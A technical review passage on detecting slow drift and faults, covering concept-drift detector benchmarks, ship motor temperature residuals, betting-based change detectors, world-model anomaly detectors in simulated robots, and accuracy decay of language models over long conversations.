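*McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) compares detectors on synthetic streams, including two that change gradually, CIRCLES and LED. EDDM had the most false positives on CIRCLES. Across all the synthetic streams, it also missed the most drifts, because its alarms came after the longest delay the comparison accepted. ADWIN had relatively many false positives on LED. RDDM, a DDM variant that discards old examples, detected drift sooner and missed fewer drifts than DDM but had more false positives, as one would expect when old examples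 dilute recent ones less.

By contrast, EDDM had the shortest delay of all the detectors in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023), but its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0%. A detector that fires constantly will soon fire after any drift, so the short delay is weak evidence that EDDM detects drift well. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) measured delay and false positives on gradual drift only for detectors that had passed a test on abrupt drift. EDDM failed that test, so the paper has no such figures for it on gradual drift, the kind EDDM was designed to detect.

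Recent comparisons haven't produced a clear winner. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) ranks ADWIN highest for finding true drifts and places it among the fastest detectors, but also among those more prone to false alarms. DDM was slower but gave fewer false alarms. On three gradual streams in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), ADWIN's F1 scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.54 and DDM's from 0.11 to 0.36. F1 combines precision with the share of drifts found, and a perfect detector would score 1.

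A fairer test adjusts every detector to the same false-alarm rate. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to set each detector so that it never fired on unchanged streams. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, avoided them only at a threshold that made it miss every drift in SEA, a standard synthetic stream. ADWIN missed 60% of the drifts in SEA.

In the 2023 analysis, DDM and ADWIN gave the fewest false alerts on unchanged streams. The two findings are compatible, since a detector can give the fewest false alerts and still give some. DDM also tests after every example and compares against the lowest value so far, so its three-standard-deviation rule does not limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole stream.

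### Ship motors whose normal temperature changes

Data from ships show that updating the baseline can be necessary. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2025) uses a combined 162 years of measurements from 45 electric motors on 15 ships. Its model predicts the temperature of the motor windings from power, speed, torque and cooling. The monitor tracks the residual, which is the actual temperature minus the predicted one.

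Maintenance had changed the motor cooling on several ships. In one case, the residuals shifted from around zero to about −7 degrees. Such a motor can overheat by several degrees before its residual returns to zero, which Tveten and Stakkeland call "blinding". Weaker cooling raises the residuals and causes false alarms on healthy motors.

One of their remedies subtracts an EWMA of earlier residuals with a half-life of eight hours. The average excludes the latest four hours to keep a fault in progress out of the baseline. An adaptive CUSUM then checks for overheating. They tested this by adding 1,000 simulated faults to the data, each of which heated part of a motor by 0.62 degrees a minute until it failed at 145 °C. They simulated rises in normal temperature by reversing the sign of real drops.

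| Change in normal temperature | Monitor | False alarms | Faults caught | Median minutes left before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | residuals, fixed baseline | 189 | 93.6% | 49 |
| Rise | residuals, delayed EWMA | 4 | 89.5% | 42 |
| Rise | fixed limit of 130 °C | 1 | 100% | 15 |
| Drop | residuals, fixed baseline | 4 | 93.1% | 48 |
| Drop | residuals, delayed EWMA | 4 | 97.0% | 56 |
| Drop | fixed limit of 130 °C | 0 | 100% | 15 |

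The delayed EWMA removes nearly all the false alarms after a rise and restores some of the lost sensitivity after a drop. The plain temperature limit catches every fault because each one passes 130 °C on its way to 145 °C, but it leaves only 15 minutes to react. Tveten and Stakkeland note that nobody could have set the limit that low without detailed records of how the motors run.

### What a moving baseline hides

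These simulated faults develop in about two hours, much faster than the baseline moves. A slower fault becomes part of the baseline, as a ramp does when a control chart uses EWMA forecasts. To see why the gap stops growing, suppose the monitor compares each reading $x_t$ with an EWMA baseline $b_{t-1}$ and then updates the baseline with weight $w$:

$$g_t = x_t - b_{t-1}, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + w g_t$$

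If the signal rises by $r$ per reading, the next gap is

$$g_{t+1} = x_t + r - b_{t-1} - w g_t = (1-w)g_t + r$$

Each update closes a share $w$ of the gap $g$, and each new reading widens it by $r$. These changes balance when $wg = r$, so the gap settles at $r/w$. Starting from zero, the gap after $n$ readings is $(r/w)(1-(1-w)^n)$, which never exceeds $r/w$.

With $w = 0.01$ and a threshold of three standard deviations, a noise-free rise slower than 0.03 standard deviations per reading never sets off an alarm. At 0.02 per reading, the gap between the signal and the moving baseline settles at 2 standard deviations, even though the signal has risen by 200 after 10,000 readings. With a fixed baseline, the same rise would pass the threshold after 150 readings.

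Scatter makes this less extreme. With bell-curve scatter of 1 standard deviation and a gap of 2, about one reading in six passes the threshold, so the alarm soon goes off. But much slower rises stay hidden. When the signal rises by 0.001 per reading, the gap is only 0.1, and the average wait for an alarm drops from about 740 readings with no rise to about 540. The arithmetic is the same if someone raises the signal slowly on purpose.

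Accumulating the gaps helps only partly. A constant gap of $r/w$ affects a CUSUM like a small lasting shift, which it can detect if its allowance is small enough. With the usual allowance of 0.5, its total trends upward only if the signal rises by more than 0.005 per reading.

### Fixed, delayed and retrained baselines

Leaving the latest $l$ readings out of the baseline increases the final gap to $r(1/w + l)$. A fault must then develop more slowly to stay hidden, but the gap is still bounded. For the ship monitor, a half-life of 480 minutes corresponds to a weight of about 0.00144 per minute, so with the four-hour delay the gap settles at about 933 times the rise per minute. The adaptive CUSUM starts to climb only when the residual passes 15 degrees. Ignoring scatter, it therefore never responds to a motor that warms by less than about one degree an hour relative to the prediction. The fixed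 limit of 130 °C would still catch this warming.

Periodic retraining replaces the whole baseline at intervals. Tveten and Stakkeland call it arguably the most common approach in practice. The gap grows between retrainings as it would with a fixed baseline, and each retraining removes most of it. The table compares four baselines, again without scatter and with a threshold of 3 standard deviations. The last column shows how long a harmless step of 5 standard deviations keeps the alarm on, which is longer with a slower baseline.

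| Baseline | Largest gap when the signal rises by $r$ per reading | Slowest rise that fires | Alarm after a harmless step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | no limit | any | until someone resets it |
| EWMA, $w = 0.01$ | $100r$ | 0.03 | 51 readings |
| Same EWMA, delayed by 100 readings | $200r$ | 0.015 | 151 readings |
| Mean of the last 1,000 readings, recomputed every 1,000 | about $1{,}500r$ | 0.002 | 400 to 1,400 readings |

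The best choice depends on how fast faults and harmless changes develop. Tveten and Stakkeland could separate them because overheating takes hours and the harmless drifts in their data last more than a day. If a fault develops as slowly as a harmless change, no setting of $w$ or the delay separates the two, and someone has to find out why the signal moved.

Retraining the model itself is riskier, because a model that learns from faulty data may reproduce the fault. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) criticises work on drift detection for assuming that an alarm should lead to retraining and for ignoring whether retraining helps. *What Changed?* gives an example in which it doesn't. The inputs to a model changed while the correct answer for each input stayed the same, but every detector that monitored errors still raised an alarm, which implied that the model should be retrained.

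### Betting against "no change"

A fixed baseline needs a detector that can run for a long time without too many false alarms. Monitoring by betting is one way to build such a detector. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the process has changed. Each reading multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1 + \lambda r_t$, where $r_t$ is the return on the bet and $\lambda$ is its size. While nothing has changed, the expected value of each return, given everything seen so far, must be zero or less.

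Under these rules the gambler cannot expect to make money from an unchanged process. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. With an alarm at 1,000 units, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, however long the stream runs. The operator can check after every reading and stop at any time without raising this limit, whereas repeated checks increase the error rate of an ordinary test.

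For a model with a normal error rate of 10%, the return could be 0.9 for an error and −0.1 for a correct answer. With a bet size of $\lambda = 0.5$, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.45 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.95. If the error rate doubles to 20%, the wealth grows by about 3.4% per example and reaches 1,000 after about 210 examples. If the error rate rises only to 12%, the wealth tends to shrink. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the wealth grows even at a 12% error rate and reaches 1,000 after about 3,300 examples. The bet size therefore works much like the allowance in a CUSUM.

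A gambler who starts long before the change loses most of the money while waiting for it. An e-detector solves this by starting a new game with a fresh unit at every reading. One version adds up the wealth of all the games:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t)$$

While nothing has changed, the expected total cannot exceed the money paid in, which is one unit per reading. The alarm sounds only when the total is at least $1/\alpha$, so on average at least $1/\alpha$ readings must pass before a false alarm. The guarantee is now a minimum ARL, and false alarms will eventually occur. In *What Changed?*, a single betting game gave no false alarms and took about 20% longer to detect changes.

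### Learning what to bet on

The operator still has to choose what to measure, and text or images can change in many ways. A narrow score may miss an unexpected change, while a broad one responds weakly to each change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns the score during monitoring. Before each new observation, the program estimates when a change might have occurred and trains a classifier to tell earlier data from later data. It then scores the new observation with that classifier and subtracts the average score of 30 calibration observations from before the change. The difference is the return on the bet. The bet stays fair because the program chooses the classifier before it sees the new observation and without using the calibration set.

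One version of the gambler works with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. Another asks a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere of a restaurant. An ensemble averages the two. Zhou and colleagues compared these with monitors whose score was fixed in advance, at the same nominal false-alarm level, on three kinds of data:

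- restaurant reviews, where the share that mention ambiance rose from 52% to 88%
- bird photographs, where the share with a yellow bill rose from 17% to 64%, or the share with a white crown from 30% to 95%
- clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and the 60 days after a model update

The language-model version was the fastest on the reviews and came close to an ideal monitor that knew the true direction of the change. A fixed monitor built around a written description of the ambiance change was slow, which surprised Zhou and colleagues. The ensemble was the fastest on the bird data.

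The clinical notes are the most realistic test, because the vendor hadn't disclosed what the update changed. All the learning monitors were much faster than the fixed ones, and the embedding version and the ensemble were the fastest. The language model's questions helped explain the alarm. After the update, clinicians less often had to restructure notes or remove unneeded content, which agreed with the rheumatologists' own reports. The change was therefore an improvement, which the hospital could not have learned from the alarm alone.

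Zhou and colleagues prove the false-alarm guarantee only asymptotically, as the calibration set grows without limit. In simulations, 30 calibration observations kept the average run length (ARL) at or above its target, while 10 fell short at the longest target, 10,000 readings. The ARL also averages over possible calibration sets, so an operator with an unrepresentative set may see more false alarms.

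The proof assumes independent observations and a calibration set drawn entirely from normal data. The language model that answers the questions must also stay the same, or the monitor may detect a change in that model instead of in the system it monitors. The formal model treats a fault as a single lasting switch, and each test stream contains one. Because the calibration set stays fixed, the baseline can't follow a slow drift, but the experiments do not measure how long the monitor would take to detect one.

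### Dependent interactions with language models

The assumption that observations are independent is hard to defend for a deployed language model. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats each interaction as a record of the prompt, the response and any feedback, all of which can depend on what came before. Users adapt to earlier answers, and the results of one tool call shape the next prompt.

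In the betting example, if one wrong answer leads a user to ask again twice and get the same wrong answer, the wealth rises by a factor of about 3 instead of 1.45, although the model is no worse than before. Xie's formulation handles this by detecting changes in the distribution of the score given the past. The bets remain fair only if the expected score accounts for that history, so the operator needs a model of how one interaction affects the next.

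Xie sets out a framework but does not test a detector. The alarm rule is again a threshold on a statistic computed from all the scores so far. The score can be the rate of refusals, the number of human corrections or the error rate for one group of users. Xie adds that earlier estimates of the system's reliability may no longer hold after an alarm, and the operator may have to suspend them and rebuild them from new data.

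## Learned anomaly detectors in simulated robots

Each of a robot's observations also depends on the previous one and on the action the robot has just taken. A neural network can learn this relation from recordings of normal operation and then predict the next observation. Researchers call such a network a world model, and its prediction error can serve as an anomaly score.

Simulated robots are useful for studying slow faults because the experimenter can choose when a fault starts and how fast it grows. In the studies below, the robot's controller, or policy, is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

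### How learned detectors score an observation

Let $s_t$ be the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $f$ the world model. The prediction error is

$$e_t = \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

and the detector fires when $e_t$, or an average of recent values, exceeds a threshold.

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, let a world model predict 16 steps ahead, average the errors and suggest an emergency stop once the average passes a threshold. In one test, a simulated arm picked up a ball and held it in place. When they suddenly tripled the gear ratio of the elbow, the smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. But it had already peaked at about 1.5 while the healthy arm was picking up the ball. A fixed threshold on this error would therefore have missed the fault or raised a false alarm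 during the pick-up. (The error in predicted rewards, which they also tracked, rose clearly at the fault.)

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a plain threshold was enough because the errors of a fully trained world model stay largely flat over time. The task with the arm and the ball is an exception.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an observation into a few numbers and rebuilds the observation from them. Its reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version, is the anomaly score. An autoencoder trained only on normal data should rebuild normal observations better than abnormal ones, though some rebuild abnormal ones just as well.

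Other detectors measure the distance from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of normal observations:

$$z_t = (s_t - \mu)^{\mathsf{T}} \Sigma^{-1} (s_t - \mu)$$

Density detectors are similar, but give high scores to observations in regions where the training data are sparse.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for learned anomaly detectors, sets most thresholds in the usual way, at a high percentile of the scores on clean data. For one prediction-error detector, it uses the highest score on a held-out set of clean data instead, a choice that matters a great deal.

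Under the distance formula, a slightly bad reading can get a score only slightly higher than normal. Suppose a robot has eight independent sensors whose readings are normally distributed. Without a fault, the distance averages 8 and exceeds 15.5 for 5% of readings. If a fault shifts every sensor's reading by half a standard deviation, the average rises only to 10, and the share above 15.5 rises to about 13%.

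### The Boiling Frog experiment

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) asks how fast a sensor fault has to grow before a detector based on prediction error fires. The experiments use four walking or running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. For each robot, Hong trained a policy for a million steps, then trained a small world model on that policy's movements.

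Each test episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 steps are normal and serve as the baseline. Hong then offsets the velocity readings by an amount that grows by $\varepsilon$ at every step, reaching about $700\varepsilon$ by step 1,000. The experiments cover 16 values of $\varepsilon$, from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 episodes for each combination of robot, detector and drift.

Hong tested three families of detector:

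- The Doubt Index keeps an EWMA of the prediction error and fires when it stays more than $z$ standard deviations above the baseline for $W$ steps in a row.
- The variance detector fires when the variance of the error over 50 steps is well above its baseline value in five consecutive windows.
- The percentile detector compares the errors in a five-step window with the 95th or 99th percentile of the baseline errors.

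In every family, Hong reports that the detection rate jumps from near 0% to near 100% as $\varepsilon$ increases. The jump happens around a critical value, $\varepsilon^*$, which depends on the robot and on the settings of the detector. These are the ranges for the Doubt Index, with the offset that each ramp would reach after 700 steps:

| Robot | Average baseline error | Critical drift $\varepsilon^*$ | Offset after 700 steps |
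|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | (usually falls first) |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |

Hong describes drift below the critical value $\varepsilon^*$ as absorbed into normal variation. However, the baseline is fixed, so it does not adapt to the drift as an updated baseline would, and the offset is still growing when the episode ends. If a detector needs an offset of a certain size, doubling the episode length roughly halves the slowest drift rate it can catch, so $\varepsilon^*$ depends on episode length as well as on the robot and the detector.

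### What moves the critical value

A stricter detector, with a higher $z$, triggers only on a steeper ramp. Hong fits the critical drift as $\varepsilon^* \propto z^{\alpha} W^{\beta}$ separately for each robot. The exponent $\alpha$ is 0.43 for HalfCheetah, so doubling $z$ raises the critical drift by about 35%. For Ant, $\alpha$ is 1.35, and doubling $z$ raises it by a factor of about 2.5. Hong attributes the difference to the heavier tails of Ant's prediction errors, meaning that large errors are more common in Ant's normal operation.

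The fits explain between 78% and 97% of the variation within each robot, but a close fit is easier to get with three constants and at most eight detector settings. In HalfCheetah, the fitted relation accounts for only about a twofold change in $\varepsilon^*$ across the settings it covers, while the reported values differ by a factor of 13. Hong left out the setting $W = 1$, which fires on a single step and gives many false alarms, and this omission may account for much of the remaining difference.

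The average baseline error does not predict the critical value $\varepsilon^*$. Hopper has by far the smallest baseline error but the highest $\varepsilon^*$. One formula for all four robots explains only 45% of the variation, and Hong concludes that the missing factor is how strongly the prediction error responds to drift in each robot. Hopper's high $\varepsilon^*$ may also have a simpler cause. The robot usually falls soon after the drift begins, which leaves less time for the offset to grow, so only a fast drift can trigger an alarm.

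False alarms can distort these figures. In Walker2d, the detectors fired in 12% to 44% of episodes even at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, which Hong treats as practically no drift. After a correction for false alarms, $\varepsilon^*$ was about 0.002 for every Doubt Index setting, so most of the apparent effect of the settings came from false alarms. The same correction would be doubtful for Ant, because its lowest critical value is 0.0001, so some of the alarms at that value may be real.

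### Is the sharp threshold a property of the world model?

Hong argues that the threshold's position depends on several factors, but that its existence and shape are properties of the world model, because every detector shows them. However, every detector also has a fixed cutoff, which alone may produce the jump.

A calculation without any robot or world model can test this. Take independent readings with bell-curve scatter and average them in blocks of 50. Raise an alarm when a block average is more than four of its own standard deviations above the baseline mean. In 700 readings there are 14 blocks, and the chance of a false alarm is about 0.04%. If the mean climbs steadily from the first reading, the chance of an alarm within the 700 readings is as follows:

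| Rise per reading (standard deviations) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 2% |
| 0.0005 | 15% |
| 0.0007 | 56% |
| 0.001 | 99% |

Detection goes from rare to almost certain when the drift rate roughly triples. On a scale that spans a factor of 5,000, as Hong's does, this looks like a sudden jump. A higher cutoff moves the jump to faster drift rates but keeps the curve much the same shape. The curve is steep because averaging cancels most of the scatter, so detection depends on chance only within a narrow range of drift rates. Squaring the prediction error could make the curve steeper still, because an offset ten times as large adds roughly a hundred times as much to the squared error.

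So a fixed cutoff on a noisy average produces the same kind of curve without a world model. Hong's test of network size also fits this explanation. World models with 128, 512 and 1,024 units per layer had different baseline errors in HalfCheetah (0.254, 0.163 and 0.145), but their detection curves were nearly the same. Hong explains that the Doubt Index divides the error by its baseline variation, so only the ratio of drift to noise matters.

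The world model affects where the jump occurs, because it determines how much of a sensor offset shows up as prediction error. To show that it also affects the shape of the curve, Hong would have to run the same detectors on a score that uses no world model, such as the raw sensor readings, and find a different curve. Hong reports no such comparison.

### Drift that oscillates

Hong also tested an offset that rises and falls as a sine wave, $\varepsilon \sin(2\pi \cdot 0.01\,t)$, which completes one cycle every 100 steps. No detector family responded to it at any intensity, and Hong calls this a fundamental limit of monitoring by prediction error.

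The comparison with the ramp is uneven because, at the same $\varepsilon$, the ramp reaches an offset of about $700\varepsilon$, while the sine wave never exceeds $\varepsilon$. Over 700 steps, the average squared offset is more than 300,000 times larger for the ramp. In HalfCheetah at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, Hong found that the ramp raised the power of the error signal to about 200 times its baseline, while the sine wave left it at 0.8 times. This difference is unsurprising, since the ramp's offset reaches 7 and the sine wave's stays within 0.01.

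Size does not explain everything, though. The largest sine wave peaks at 0.5, and the more sensitive settings for Ant caught ramps that never reached that value. Hong argues that positive and negative offsets cancel over each cycle. That would apply to a score that adds up signed errors, but the prediction error here is squared, so offsets of either sign can increase it. The Walker2d result is also puzzling, because detectors that fire in 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift should not drop to zero under a sine wave unless Hong used different settings or subtracted the false alarms. A test using ramps and sine waves of the same average size would show whether prediction error misses oscillating faults.

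### Robots that fall before the alarm

In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the policy often fails before any detector raises an alarm, which Hong calls "collapse before awareness". At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the average fall comes 25 steps after the drift begins, and no detector raises an alarm in time. Hong estimates that the detectors need about 50 steps of data after the drift begins. Walker2d shows a milder form of the problem, while HalfCheetah and Ant are stable enough to avoid it.

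Hopper falls in about half of all episodes even with almost no drift. With drift, it falls in more than 99% of episodes at nearly every intensity. The problem is therefore most serious at intermediate intensities, where drift makes the robot fall before the alarm is triggered. At very high intensities, the detectors trigger within a few steps.

By Hong's own account, Hopper's detectors work just above the critical drift of about 0.01, fail at 0.05 and work again at much higher values. This pattern contradicts the claim that detection always follows a single S-shaped curve. An operator who tested only very slow and very fast drift would miss the dangerous range in between.

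A detector that collected evidence for longer before triggering would do worse here. Hong recommends monitoring from outside the robot. Measuring how close the robot is to falling might also give an earlier warning than prediction error, much as the plain temperature limit caught every overheating ship motor in Tveten and Stakkeland's data.

### A ramp against a sudden fault

OOD-RL-Bench compares slow and sudden faults across more types of detector. Mittag and colleagues ran eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a marked spot. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault begins after 166. Three of their nine faults are relevant here:

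- In a regime switch, the recorded readings jump at once to a different average and a wider spread.
- In dynamics scaling, every movement of the craft suddenly becomes larger than it should be.
- In gradual drift, the same enlargement builds up over 200 steps and then stays constant.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well a detector separates faulty scores from clean ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Scores often rise towards the end of a run even when nothing is wrong. Comparing each faulty run with clean scores from the same time steps corrects for this, and it lowered one detector's average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539.

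The table shows the detector with the best AUROC for each fault. The false-alarm column gives the share of clean scores above a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty scores. The delay column uses the detector's actual threshold instead, and delays cannot exceed 334 steps.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime switch, sudden | density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 steps |
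| Dynamics scaling, sudden | prediction error | 0.927 | 17% | 297 steps |
| Gradual drift, 200-step ramp | prediction error | 0.869 | 49% | 326 steps |

The regime switch is much easier to detect than the ramp, but it is a different fault. Comparing the ramp with sudden dynamics scaling isolates the effect of slow growth, which lowers the AUROC by only 0.06. The drop is small partly because the ramp is at full size for the last 40% of the period after onset. A ramp that kept growing until the end of the run would be harder to detect.

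The prediction-error detector separates faulty from clean scores better than any other on the ramp, but it rarely fires in time because its threshold, the highest score on clean validation data, is too high. A detector that uses statistics from a short window of readings has a lower AUROC on the ramp, 0.799, but fires after an average of 81 steps.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison with ten policies per environment and five levels of severity. They obtained results for the ramp in LunarLander, in Acrobot (a two-part pendulum that has to swing upwards) and in the video game Breakout, where the ramp takes 400 steps. Each cell gives the AUROC for the sudden fault and then for the ramp:

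| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.67 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.84 / 0.77 |
| Windowed statistics | 0.72 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.92 / 0.85 |
| CUSUM on sensor readings | 0.49 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.63 / 0.61 |

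The type of score affects detection far more than whether the fault is sudden or gradual. In Acrobot, the gradual ramp lowers the prediction-error detector's performance by about 0.05, while replacing prediction error with reconstruction error lowers it by about 0.37. No type of score is best everywhere, since windowed statistics beat prediction error in Breakout but do much worse in Acrobot.

### Why CUSUM did badly

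CUSUM's average AUROC over the nine faults in Mittag and colleagues' study was 0.495, no better than guessing. They had expected it to suit gradual faults, as it should, because it adds up small deviations.

In the later study, the CUSUM probably performed poorly because it accumulated the deviation of each sensor reading from its average on clean data. A landing spacecraft has no constant average position or speed, so these deviations build up in normal flight too. A fault can also enlarge the spacecraft's movements without shifting the average of any reading. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about a CUSUM that accumulates prediction errors.

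Hong tried CUSUM on prediction errors and found false alarms in more than 95% of episodes without drift. Hong concludes that such methods are fundamentally unsuited to the task because normal prediction errors do not stay at a constant level. A false-alarm rate that high also means the threshold was too low for the data. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown how to set the threshold. They run CUSUM on clean episodes, record the highest total in each, and choose a threshold that only 1% of those totals exceed.

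This controls false alarms if later clean episodes resemble the calibration set, but it cannot make a poor score more informative. In one test, Nasvytis and colleagues made each random noise value depend on the one before, without making the noise larger. One-step prediction error had an AUROC of 0.51 on this change, and a CUSUM on that score had a recorded delay of 200 steps, the value used for no detection. With scores from DEXTER, their own detector, which looks at patterns over ten steps, the CUSUM fired after about 20 steps.

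The ramp results give less support for accumulation. In the later study by Mittag and colleagues, adding a CUSUM to DEXTER lowered its AUROC on the ramp in all three environments, for example from 0.71 to 0.66 in Acrobot. AUROC penalises a total that starts near zero and takes time to build up, even if it eventually leads to a reliable alarm.

The average delays on sudden faults, 46 steps for DEXTER and 132 with the CUSUM added, are not a fair comparison either. The plain version's threshold flags 5% of clean steps, while the CUSUM's is set to raise an alarm in about 5% of clean episodes. A detector that fired at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of only 19 steps.

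Averaging recent scores did help the prediction-based detector built by Mittag and colleagues. They corrected each score for its normal level at that time step, then averaged the scores over 20 steps. The averaging raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 on four sudden faults of medium severity and added four steps of delay. A CUSUM on scores corrected this way would avoid Hong's main objection, but neither study tested one on a ramp.

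### What simulation leaves untested

Correcting for the time step works because simulated episodes all start in the same way and are about the same length. A machine that runs for months has no such episodes. Its normal errors may depend on the weather, the load or the time since the last service, and the operator would have to model each of these.

The slow faults were also quick by industrial standards, developing over 200 to 700 steps. They always developed from a known starting point, and the clean runs contained no lasting harmless changes like the cooling repairs on the ships. The experiments therefore can't show whether a learned score separates a slow fault from slow but harmless ageing. Mittag and colleagues also set thresholds on 20 clean episodes per policy, far too few to check a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 episodes.

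Hong's drift is a smooth offset in a fixed direction, added to the velocity readings of robots with small world models. Hong did not test cameras or larger world models. The ramp in OOD-RL-Bench changes the robots' movement instead of their sensor readings. It made the simulation unstable in HalfCheetah and Ant, the two robots in which Hong's detectors worked best, so the benchmark has no ramp results for them.

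Domberg and Schildbach hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick while it was flying. The blow produced a clear peak in the prediction error, but errors during normal flight were larger and more variable than in a simulation of the same flight. A slow fault would therefore have to grow further in the real quadcopter than in the simulated one before its errors stood out.

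## Language models that lose accuracy during long conversations

A conversation with a language model contains a feedback loop much like a robot's, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next. An early mistake can therefore affect everything that follows. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) measured how accuracy changes over 100 turns and tested whether a monitor without access to the correct answers would give any warning.

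### A hundred turns of bookkeeping

In Şenol's dialogues, the model must track a budget, the stock in several warehouses, the contents of laboratory containers or a chain of project milestones. Each turn reports some events and asks one question. One turn might report that warehouse B received 40 crates of a part, and the next might ask how many crates it now holds. A separate program keeps an exact record and computes the correct answer at every turn.

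Accuracy could fall in such a dialogue simply because the questions get harder. To rule this out, Şenol defined 12 difficulty levels and tested each model on single questions first. A level is "easy" if the model should get 75% to 92% of its questions right, and "hard" if it should get 35% to 65% right. Some dialogues stay easy or hard throughout and serve as the unchanged streams for setting thresholds. In the others, difficulty changes at scheduled turns, the earliest being turn 34.

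Three models each went through 30 dialogues in two versions. In one version the model sees the full history, including its own earlier replies. In the other it sees only the current turn and a verified state summary, which is the program's exact record of where things stood after the previous turn. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
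|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Harder questions do not explain the fall in accuracy. Even in the dialogues that stayed easy, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary.

The cause is less clear, because the summary shortens the input, removes the model's earlier replies and supplies a correct state all at once. A smaller experiment by Şenol comes closer to isolating the effect of the replies. It used 48 maths problems that the user reveals over four to nine turns. Removing the model's replies raised final success from 69% to 90% for GPT-4o-mini and from 6% to 35% for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout also improved, from 85% to 96%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

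Other experiments also show that earlier replies can do harm, though not always much. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum and planted errors in the record of their past answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 short conversations, and scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was concentrated in certain replies. In a sample of 237 conversations with worse results than the single-message version of the same task, changing one well-chosen reply improved the result in 64%. It is unknown how much of the collapse in Şenol's 100-turn dialogues comes from the replies, because Şenol did not run the long dialogues with only the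 replies removed.

### Signals that stayed calm

A deployed assistant has no program beside it that knows the right answers, so a monitor has to work from the replies. Three of the signals Şenol tested need no answer key:

- consistency, the rate at which repeated samples from the same context give the same answer
- coherence, which is high when consecutive steps in the model's reasoning do not contradict each other
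- stability, the similarity in wording between the repeated samples

These are the averages for GPT-4o-mini with the full history:

| Signal | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A trigger that fires when stability drops too low would have been useless here at any threshold, because stability rose. Consistency also rose over turns 6 to 15, while accuracy halved, and it fell mostly after accuracy had been lost.

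Suppose the model starts from a count of 300 crates in a warehouse that actually holds 260. If 40 more arrive, the model adds them correctly and answers 340, and it will probably give the same answer every time. The samples agree and no step contradicts another. All three signals measure how the replies relate to each other, so a wrong starting figure doesn't affect them.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which AI agents act on an outdated fact even though the current one is in their input. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding that the probability a model assigns to its own words can rise when a user persuades it to give a wrong answer.

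One could instead treat rising stability as the alarm, but that would work only if stability stays flat in conversations that are going well. The study has no data on this. Şenol drew the repeated samples only in the full-history version and, for budget reasons, completed them only for GPT-4o-mini.

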